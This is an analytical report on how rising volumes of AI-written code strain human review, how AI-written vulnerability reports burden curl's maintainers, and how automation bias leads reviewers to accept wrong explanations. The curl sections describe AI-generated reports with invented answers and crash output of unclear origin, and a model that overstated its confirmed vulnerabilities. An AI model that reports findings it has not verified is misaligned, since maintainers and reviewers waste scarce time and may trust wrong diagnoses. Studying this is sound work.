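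## Code review under a growing volume of AI-written changes

A developer who accepts a wrong diagnosis usually still needs a reviewer to approve the resulting change before it joins the main code. Review is often the last chance for a person to question the diagnosis. AI tools now produce many more changes for reviewers to read, and records from several companies show how this has affected review. These records cover new features and routine maintenance as well as bug fixes.

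### What reviewers caught before AI

Even before AI, reviewers spent less effort on finding bugs than most people assume. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied review at Microsoft, where developers and managers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only about 14% of the classified comments were about defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors. Comments on improving working code, for example by making it easier to read, were about twice as common. Reviewers had most trouble understanding a change and the reason for it.

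A plausible but wrong explanation of a bug is hard to catch in an ordinary code review. The code may be tidy and do what its author intended, even though the author is wrong about what caused the failure. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to investigate the failure as well as read the change.

SmartBear, a company that sells review software, analysed about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when a change was longer than a few hundred lines, or when they read faster than about 450 lines an hour. Part of the decline could be because long changes had fewer defects per line to find, since they may include more simple, repetitive code. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the analysis couldn't show how many defects reviewers missed. The usual advice to keep changes small rests partly on this kind of evidence.

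Developers haven't always followed such advice. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers. Their main difficulties with review were getting timely feedback, dealing with large changes and understanding why the changes were made. Only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review.

Johnson and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers about why they did not make more use of *static analysis* tools, which search code for likely mistakes without running it. False alarms and the number of warnings were among the main reasons. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) explain that Google limits this problem by requiring that checks shown to developers during review have less than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings that developers see but do nothing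 about.

AI reviewers could easily exceed a limit of this kind. If one program in ten had a bug, 35% to 59% of the alarms in Farrag's tests would be false, depending on which labels are right. But Google's measure counts a warning as a success when a developer acts on it, so it would miss a false alarm that convinces a developer to change correct code. The limit therefore does less to protect developers from convincing false alarms than from warnings they recognise as useless, which take little time each.

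### Longer reviews at 655 firms

The largest set of company records comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton used its data in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper they updated on 14 November 2026. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the update draws on 445 million work records, such as code changes and calendar entries, from about 720,000 engineers at 655 firms between the start of 2021 and August 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet.

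| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Time from the start of review to approval | +58.5% |
| Total time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Resolved issues (finished items of planned work) | +13.7%, borderline evidence |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

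The total rose slightly less than either of its two parts, which could not happen if all three were simple averages for the same changes. Chen and Stratton presumably estimated the three figures separately, so the small differences between the figures mean little.

Jellyfish described a preliminary version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, that found no significant increase in features shipped. In a related post, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from its first business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, and warned that more independent agents might have very different effects. The November version separates the older assistants from agents, and found that the assistants had essentially no effect on resolved issues, while agents may have increased the number resolved by 13.7%.

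When Jellyfish wrote about the preliminary version, its own data and reports from its customers suggested that pull requests were moving through companies faster. But with agents, pull requests now take over 50% longer to be approved.

The day before reading the update, Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to extra code by approving it without much thought. But comments per change went up, and Chen and Stratton estimate that firms moved labour from coding (down 22.7%) to review (up 43.4%). Because of these records, Woodruff now argues that reviewers are doing their job under a heavy load, and that the bad changes they caught account for the gap between the 35.7% rise in pull requests and the 13.7% rise in finished work.

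Some of it probably does. But the same gap would appear if developers split work into more pull requests, if finished changes waited longer in the queue, or if AI wrote more code than each planned item needed. The flat count of bug reports fits Woodruff's account, but it would also be flat if nobody had found the extra errors yet. Woodruff also points out that firms paying for this kind of software may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor substitute for outages as a measure.

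Firms cannot easily clear the review queue by hiring. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Familiarity is probably also the best protection against a plausible but wrong explanation, since a reviewer who knows how the database behaves may doubt that a larger connection pool will fix the problem. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% over the five years to 2031 if review improves only at its present pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. These are projections from a model, but they give managers a strong reason to want faster approvals, whether or not reviewers can check changes any faster.

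Other records also show that reviewers have more to read. At Meta, according to Houck, significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 106% over about a year, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting for review.

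*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI for more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time was 91% longer and the average pull request was 154% larger. Faros AI, Jellyfish and Houck's employer DX all sell products that measure such problems, so they have some interest in finding them. Meta sells no such product, and its figures are consistent with this pattern.

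### Why far more code led to few more releases

Chen and Stratton compared firms, while Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared what the two did next.

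The study distinguishes autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task unattended. Developers who adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many *commits* (saved sets of changes), opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages, at each of which people combine the previous stage's output with their own effort. A key quantity, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, people need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At high values, a team can use much more of one and much less of the other with little loss.

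Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At that elasticity, if the price of human effort rose 10% relative to AI output, a team would raise its ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%, because it would still need people for most of what they were doing.

The standard formula for this relationship shows how strict a limit this is. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weight on both inputs, final output is

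Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's output and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration. The table shows how final output grows as A increases and H stays at 1, with an elasticity of 1 for comparison.

| AI output | Final output, elasticity 0.25 | Final output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +21% | +41% |
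| Ten times as much | +26% | +216% |
| Unlimited | +26% | Unlimited |

With the lower elasticity, doubling the AI's output achieves most of the possible gain, and further increases add almost nothing unless people also do more. Once the AI produces ten times as much, 10% more human effort raises final output by almost 10%.

The largest drop, from 17 times the lines to 2.8 times the commits, happens before anyone else reviews the code, so the figures don't show that reviewers cause the whole slowdown. A developer may discard much of what an agent writes, or put more lines in each commit. Review can explain only part of the later drop, from 2.5 times the pull requests to 1.3 times the releases, because "human effort" at that stage also includes merging changes, testing the whole product and deciding when a release is worthwhile. Some projects may also release on a schedule.

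The data come mainly from public projects, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used new apps. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew but their total use did not. The figure of 0.25 describes past tools and could rise if future AI output needs less checking. Demirer and Musolff disclose that they are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and provided some of the data.

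### A company that doubled its pull requests

At one company, a large amount of extra code got through review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools.

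The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attributed an increase of about 46% to adopting and using AI, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed that month. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once. Better models or AI reviewers may have contributed, but the data cannot separate their effects from those of other changes at the company.

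The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than pull requests overall, but He et al. could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

The company did this with far less human review per change. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

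| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number each reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, with the extra changes getting either a quick approval or no human review. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

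This is close to the rubber-stamping that Woodruff stopped believing in. Both sets of records can be right, because Chen and Stratton estimate an average across 655 firms, while He and colleagues chose a company with a public target and an unusually strong push for AI. A target for merged pull requests rewards approval, and a reviewer who spends an hour disproving a diagnosis lowers the count.

### Whether reverts measure quality

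Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Their main evidence is *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company, and it did not rise when a developer adopted AI. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature, within 7 or 14 days.

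These results are evidence against the fear that unread AI code would quickly break the product. If the extra changes had been much worse, developers would have had to revert many of them, and that should show up in a sample of over a hundred thousand pull requests. But even if the share of changes that are reverted stays flat, the total number of reverts can rise as the number of changes does. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, reverts per developer were about 1.4 times as high as before, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

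The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while difficult work gets worse. For example, a team might make 100 difficult changes a month and revert 4 of them. After adopting AI, it makes the same number of difficult changes but reverts 6, and it adds 100 easy changes, of which it reverts 1. The overall revert rate falls from 4% to 3.5%, although the rate for difficult changes rises from 4% to 6%.

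In the study, pull requests with the company's AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This means that developers seldom labelled reverts as AI-written, which is unsurprising when reverting a change may take one click. It doesn't mean that they reverted AI-written changes less often.

Reverts are an especially poor measure of wrong diagnoses. Before anyone reverts a change, they have to notice a problem, trace it to that change, and decide that removing it is better than adding to it. In the connection-pool example, a pool of 120 stops the timeouts for a while, so nobody reverts the change. When the timeouts return, removing the larger pool would make matters worse, so a developer adds another change. The records would show two successful bug fixes, probably months apart and outside any 14-day window.

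Meta's experience shows how much a revert rate depends on which changes are counted. Houck describes RADAR, a Meta system that reviews changes with AI and other automatic checks and can approve them without a person. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and passed over 331,000 into the main code. Meta reverted these about a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents about one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR handles only changes it has already judged low or medium risk. The low rates are therefore good evidence that it picks safe changes, but they are weak evidence that automatic review is as good as a person's when a wrong diagnosis would do damage.

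Other measures of quality conflict. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites the 2025 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, in which AI adoption was associated with higher output but less stable delivery. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* gives figures from CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically. Across 28 million runs, only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. But a failed build means an automatic check caught a problem, so this figure may have little to do with near misses, which tend to pass such checks. Faros AI counted 9% more bugs on teams with heavy AI use, while Chen and Stratton found no significant change. These results make a collapse in quality unlikely, but a slow build-up of fixes that treat the wrong cause remains quite possible.

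### Reviewers' own accounts

Pull request records contain little about what reviewers were thinking. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, about 9% of the people they contacted. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

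Of the developers who had worked before AI-written code became common, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. The survey also asked how often particular problems occurred and whether that had changed.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
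| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer spent extra time understanding a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

"Subtly incorrect" code is the survey item closest to a near miss. Interviewees described changes that passed their tests or fixed a local problem but had harmful effects that only someone who knew the product deeply could foresee. One recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their email. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. This fix had a harmful side effect rather than a wrong diagnosis, but the survey item covers both, along with plain coding mistakes.

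The table also shows that descriptions have improved, probably because AI writes them, while authors have become less able to explain what they submit. These changes are more worrying together than separately because a clear and complete description used to be decent evidence that the author understood the problem, and reviewers can no longer rely on it. They also have to be careful with changes from trusted colleagues, since they don't know how much of a change the colleague has read. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as they once reviewed only an intern's. Another asks authors why they did something a certain way and gets the reply "AI just did this and I left it like that".

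Interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments and repeated mistakes, but survey respondents said this happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads see more of the problem. If so, company-wide averages may hide how much time the most experienced reviewers lose, and they are the most likely to review a difficult bug fix.

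### AI review without shorter queues

Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to review code themselves, and 93% had seen an automatic reviewer comment on a change. Of those who had used it, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. However, respondents who used it more did not find it easier to keep up, and those who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

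AI review probably didn't cause that extra difficulty. One interviewee built a review agent because reviewing the incoming changes could have taken eight hours a day, and a heavy load may have led others to adopt AI too. The comparison also has little power to detect a benefit, because only 1% of people at the company had no contact with AI review. The survey therefore can't show how long the queues would be without it.

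Still, AI review might save less time than its users feel it does, because somebody has to check the AI's comments. Of the respondents who answered these questions, 35% said the comments were inaccurate at least half the time, 53% found them too long or complex that often, and 28% found them hard or slow to verify. One interviewee described AI comments that looked reasonable but made no sense, and said authors introduced new problems by changing their code to match. If the original change also contains a wrong diagnosis, somebody has to check both the diagnosis and the comment.

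Reviewers who check the AI's comments still need to read the change themselves. Of the respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate. One developer avoided running an AI review on a colleague's change, because whoever starts it becomes responsible for verifying everything it produces. Reviewers may also feel faster than they are, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Even if AI speeds up each review, the queue can still grow if authors' output increases faster than review speed.

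### Surveys of developers

Larger surveys cover AI errors directly, though in less detail. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. He and colleagues cite its 2026 survey as finding that more than 70% of developers use AI daily. The 2025 survey, which Stack Overflow says had more than 49,000 respondents, included a question about frustrations with AI tools. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", the most common complaint, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time.

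The 66% and 45.2% figures are among the most quoted on the subject, but people often read too much into them, and neither measures time spent. The 66% is the share of developers who have met the problem, and they could be seeing one such answer a month or ten a day, so a developer cannot use it as an error rate in the break-even formula. The 45.2% concerns debugging code that an AI wrote, which is a different task from checking an AI's explanation of a bug in existing code.

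The respondents are not a random sample of developers either. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, and that its question about AI use changed in 2026, so comparisons between years need care. Respondents in 2025 were also describing older tools, which were wrong more often. Still, their responses show that developers are familiar with AI answers that are wrong but close enough to right to be tempting, and that these bother them more than any other fault on the list.

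### Waiting time and minutes of attention

Most of the time recorded between opening a pull request and approving it is spent waiting, so one that takes 60% longer to be approved has not necessarily taken 60% more of anyone's attention. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how faster coding can lengthen review queues, and a simple calculation shows how easily this can happen.

Suppose one reviewer works eight hours a day and takes an average of 48 minutes per change, enough to handle ten a day. Changes arrive at random, averaging eight a day. The standard formula for such a queue, which also assumes that review times vary a lot, gives the average time a change waits before its review starts.

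| Situation | Changes per day | Attention per change | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 48 minutes | 3.2 working hours |
| More changes | 9 | 48 minutes | 7.2 working hours |
| Changes that are harder to check | 8 | 54 minutes | 8.1 working hours |

One additional change a day more than doubles the wait, even though no change needs more attention. Spending six extra minutes on each change has a slightly larger effect. Waiting times alone therefore don't show whether the reviewer received more changes or more confusing ones. Near misses can also delay changes that contain no error, because an extra hour spent on one misleading explanation makes everything behind it in the queue wait an hour longer.

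Even after a review begins, most of the elapsed time is not spent reviewing. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to merging, after adjustments for author, month and size. That period includes lunch, meetings, nights and the wait for the author's replies. Human reviewers left about 9% more comments on these changes, which suggests somewhat closer attention. The number of review rounds did not rise, so developers did not seem to need more attempts to get the changes right.

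Chen and Stratton's labour estimate probably comes closest to measuring attention. If review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, and both figures describe the same firms, labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 / 1.357). Most of the extra labour would then come from having more changes to review. The increase per change would also be much smaller than one might infer from the 58.5% rise in review time, though this depends on how well hours of work can be estimated from records of comments and approvals.

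None of these records shows how much review time went to wrong diagnoses. They look the same whether a reviewer returns a change because it treats the wrong cause or because a variable is badly named. He and colleagues could identify bug fixes by their titles, but not which of those fixes had wrong explanations. To measure the review time, someone would have to take a sample of AI-written bug fixes, establish the true cause of each failure, and find out how long reviewers spent on the fixes with wrong diagnoses.

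## AI-written bug reports sent to open-source maintainers

When someone uses AI to write a bug report for an open-source project, the sender asks the AI and the maintainers check its answer. In the break-even calculation, the same developer did both and could stop asking if this wasted too much time. The sender may also be a stranger, whereas a reviewer at a company usually knows who wrote a change and can ask them to check it again. A bug report is a debugging hypothesis because the sender claims that a certain piece of code causes a certain failure. In a *vulnerability report*, the sender also claims that an attacker could exploit the fault.

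The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over networks and is built into phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the vulnerability reports it receives.

### Cheap to send, expensive to check

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupies three or four of the seven people on curl's security team. Each of them spends perhaps 30 minutes on it, and sometimes as long as three hours, so a single report takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others may have only three hours a week for it, so one bad report can take all the time a volunteer has for curl that week.

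In slides for a 2026 talk, Stenberg put the cost of asking a language model for a security problem to report at "almost zero". Until the end of January 2026, the sender could also hope for money from curl's *bug bounty*, a scheme that paid for valid reports. By July 2025, it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each.

Suppose a sender spends ten minutes on a report and values that time at $5. Sending it is worthwhile on average if it has more than a 0.45% chance of being valid (5 / 1,100). If every report just met that threshold, the maintainers would spend at least 330 hours for each valid one (1.5 / 0.0045). Checking the report first would take the sender more time and help them avoid only weak penalties. A false report lowered the sender's reputation score on HackerOne, the platform curl uses to receive reports, and curl could ban the sender, but in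 either case a new user could open another account.

Some people have suggested charging a deposit and refunding it for proper reports. A $50 deposit would raise the sender's threshold to (5 + 50) / (1,100 + 50), or about 5%. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. Many senders also seemed to believe they were helping, and those who overestimate their chance of being right might pay the deposit anyway.

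### A false report of a buffer overflow

In December 2023, a HackerOne user called hackers_ sent curl *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (2024), a report that became public a few days later. WebSocket keeps a two-way connection open between two computers. A *buffer overflow* happens when a program copies more data into a block of memory than it can hold, which may let an attacker take control of the program. The user linked to a line where curl copies a value with `strcpy`, which does not check whether the value fits, and claimed that a value that was too long would cause an overflow.

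Much of this was true. The line did use `strcpy`, which programmers have good reason to be wary of. The user also proposed a fix that limited the copy's length. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg recalls that the report was neat, detailed and better than most first reports, and that the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne.

The report claimed an overflow, but the surrounding code already checked the length before copying. Refuting the claim required reading that code, because the line on its own appeared to support it. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes, found no overflow and asked the sender where it would happen. He closed the report the same afternoon, after several more questions and several invented answers. Failing to find an overflow doesn't prove that there isn't one, which is probably why he read the code three times.

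One step in the sender's instructions for reproducing the overflow was to "provide" a value larger than the buffer, but the sender included no request that anyone could run. In October 2025, another user, aybanda (2025), reported the same copy, mentioning the earlier length check but still calling the copy unsafe. Both reports are in *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, Stenberg's list of 36 reports that he considers "slop", meaning AI output that the sender has not properly checked.

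Some false reports include what looks like proof. In May 2025, evilginx sent *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), with attack code, a crash message and details of the overwritten memory. The crash message appears under the heading "Expected Output", so it may not have come from a real run. Harry Sintonen's post *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone* describes the report as convincing at a glance but too vague for the project to reproduce. In a weekly email of September 19, 2025, Stenberg mentioned two other reports whose test code did not use curl.

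### How the share of valid reports changed

The share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the bounty in 2019 to about the end of 2023 | 415 in total | 15% | 19% mostly ordinary bugs, 66% neither |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | About 20% AI slop |
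| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | More ordinary bugs than before |

AI slop made up only about a fifth of the reports in early 2025, so it can't account for the whole fall in the share of valid reports. If the other four fifths had been valid 15% of the time, the overall share would have been 12% (0.8 × 0.15), not 5%. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", reports that he often suspected were AI-written but could not immediately identify as such. Senders seldom named their tools, so he had to judge from the writing.

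In May 2025, curl began asking everyone who sent a report whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent slop. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, Stenberg wrote that the project had not yet received any valid reports made with AI help. Valid ones arrived within months, but the slop continued. In an email of December 13, 2025, Stenberg counted six reports in a week, of which two were clearly slop and one was a real problem. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication.

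curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026. According to its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the money gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". It also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. In an email on February 12, 2026, Stenberg noted fewer reports but some slop in the new inbox. The move to GitHub turned out to be a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying rewards, as Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026).

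According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop then stopped being a problem, even though senders used AI for almost every report. The end of the bounty may have driven away people who wanted quick money, but better AI tools probably mattered more. The number of reports rose after the rewards stopped. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. His informal poll attracted people who had something to report, and it produced no figures for the other projects.

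The wrong reports also changed. In the email of April 11, 2026, Stenberg described a week with seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability. Many recent reports had concerned unclear documentation or real bugs that were not security problems. Such reports identify a real defect but are wrong about its effect, which can be hard even for an expert to judge. In his email of April 18, Stenberg described confirming a vulnerability, then changing his mind and calling it "just a bug".

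### Hours of checking per valid report

Dividing the time spent on each report by the share of valid reports gives the hours of checking for each real vulnerability.

| Work per report | 5% valid | 15% valid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people for 30 minutes (1.5 hours) | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 people for 1 hour (4 hours) | 80 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 people for 3 hours (12 hours) | 240 hours | 80 hours |

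The bottom row is probably too high for an average, because Stenberg wrote that reports only sometimes take three hours. He gave these times from memory, in a post about how much bad reports wear people out, and nobody has published a log of the hours. His estimates also leave out the later work on a valid report, such as writing a fix and a public warning.

The share of reports that were valid recovered from 5% to 15%, which cut the checking time per valid report by two thirds if each report took as long to check as before. But by May 2026 the reports were typically very long and detailed. If a typical report now takes four hours to check instead of one and a half, maintainers spend about 27 hours for each valid report, only slightly less than the 30 hours they spent in 2025.

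The total workload rose in any case. In early 2025, checking two reports a week at 1.5 hours each took three hours. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the project was receiving more than one report a day. Seven a week would take 10.5 hours at the same speed, or 28 hours if each took four. In return, the project would learn of about one real vulnerability a week instead of one every ten weeks. Whether that is a good use of time depends on how long the team would need to find the same flaws on its own, which nobody has estimated. The figures also leave out valid reports that the team wrongly rejected.

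### Reports that found real faults

The first accurate report that seemed to come from an AI tool reached curl in August 2025. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg attributes it to Big Sleep, a Google team that uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, which has its own AI analysis tools, reported a real vulnerability the same month.

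Rogers's first list led to about 50 separate fixes. The rest of the list included some false alarms and many minor points that the maintainers didn't think were worth changing. In an email on October 17, 2025, Stenberg reported that the team had worked through all 809 issues from the two tools and fixed the roughly 15% that were real problems.

That is about the same percentage as for vulnerability reports before AI, but the work seems to have gone much faster. Stenberg and fellow maintainer Stefan Eissing got through most of Rogers's first list in a couple of days. If each worked two ten-hour days, they spent about 12 minutes per issue and 48 minutes per fix. Most of the fixes were for ordinary bugs, which are worth less than vulnerabilities, so the 48 minutes can't be compared directly with the hours in the table. Still, a low share of valid reports is much easier to tolerate when each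 wrong one takes a few minutes to reject.

Part of the difference was in how the issues were written. One concerned a memory leak, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. The issue identified a line where a function returned early and, eight lines down, the call that should have released the memory. A maintainer could check this by reading about ten lines of code. The false WebSocket report also linked to an exact line, but the evidence that mattered was outside that line. Rogers and Fort also kept discussing their findings with the team, which most senders of slop had no reason to do. Stenberg doesn't say how much either of them filtered the results before reporting them.

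A single serious report can also change the project's plans. In "Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities" (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had brought its October 2026 release forward by a few weeks because one report revealed a flaw it rated high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. He didn't say whether the sender had used AI, though in April he had seen signs of AI in almost every report.

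Even powerful tools can report ordinary bugs and known limitations as vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes an analysis he received of curl's code by Mythos, an Anthropic model. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of review, curl's security team confirmed only one. Of the others, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation. The tool had rechecked each finding against the source code before listing it, but this didn't settle whether a known limitation counted as a vulnerability. The analysis also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few false alarms.

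Anthropic's figures for other projects are much better. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source code that Mythos had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the curl sample had only five findings, in code that people had already searched unusually thoroughly. Anthropic also arranged the assessment of the 1,752 reported flaws, so maintainers did not have to do all the checking themselves.

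Since autumn 2026, curl has also received security findings by automated email. It joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic periodically scans important open-source projects and tells the maintainers about any security problems it finds. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first email arrived on November 5.

### A month without reports

The maintainers' workload remained heavy even after the reports improved. In May 2026, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on vulnerability reports, and he worried about his team's health. As he explained in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers with paid support contracts.

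The maintainers used the break for holidays, and for code and proposed changes they had neglected. In "What the bliss taught us", Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. However, the project would normally have learned of about five vulnerabilities in July, based on one report a day with 15% of them valid. Attackers could have found the same flaws in the meantime, and Stenberg acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether they had.

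Stenberg expected curl to receive a flood of saved-up reports in August, but in his email of August 8, 2026, he counted seven in the first week, one of them valid, which was about the normal rate. Perhaps many senders had never run their tools on curl in July, or had turned to other projects. Stenberg is also on the security teams of several projects that stayed open, where reports had not really slowed down.

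## Why reviewers accept wrong explanations

In early 2025, about 95% of the reports sent to curl did not describe a real vulnerability, so its maintainers had good reason to doubt each new one. A developer whose AI assistant is usually right has much less reason to doubt its explanations. Psychologists were studying people who rely on tools that are usually right decades before language models existed, mostly by testing pilots, radiologists and laboratory volunteers.

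### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. A reviewer who glances at an AI-written bug fix and approves it because the last thirty were fine is probably complacent. *Automation bias* means letting the system's answer replace one's own search for evidence, which can happen even during an hour of careful work. A reviewer shows this bias if they read that the connection pool is full, confirm that it is, and don't think to check the queries.

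In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap because both depend on attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem that the system did not point out, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. In code review, approving a faulty change that an AI reviewer passed is an error of omission, and changing correct code after a false alarm is an error of commission. Both problems occurred in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

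Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how workload affects people's ability to notice automation failures. Volunteers did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes failed to respond to a fault. They noticed 82% of these failures when the system's reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, they noticed failures well in both conditions. A developer supervising three agents has divided attention, like the busy volunteers, but one investigating a single outage does not.

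Less reliable systems keep people more alert, but people using them can still do worse than those working without them. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people working by hand. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people may do better without an aid once its reliability drops below about 70 to 75%.

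A reviewer who skips checks is not necessarily complacent, because a reviewer can sensibly stop checking once errors are rare enough, as in Lijo's calculation. To judge whether a reviewer is complacent, a team needs to know the AI's error rate and how much harm a missed error would do, and few teams know either.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

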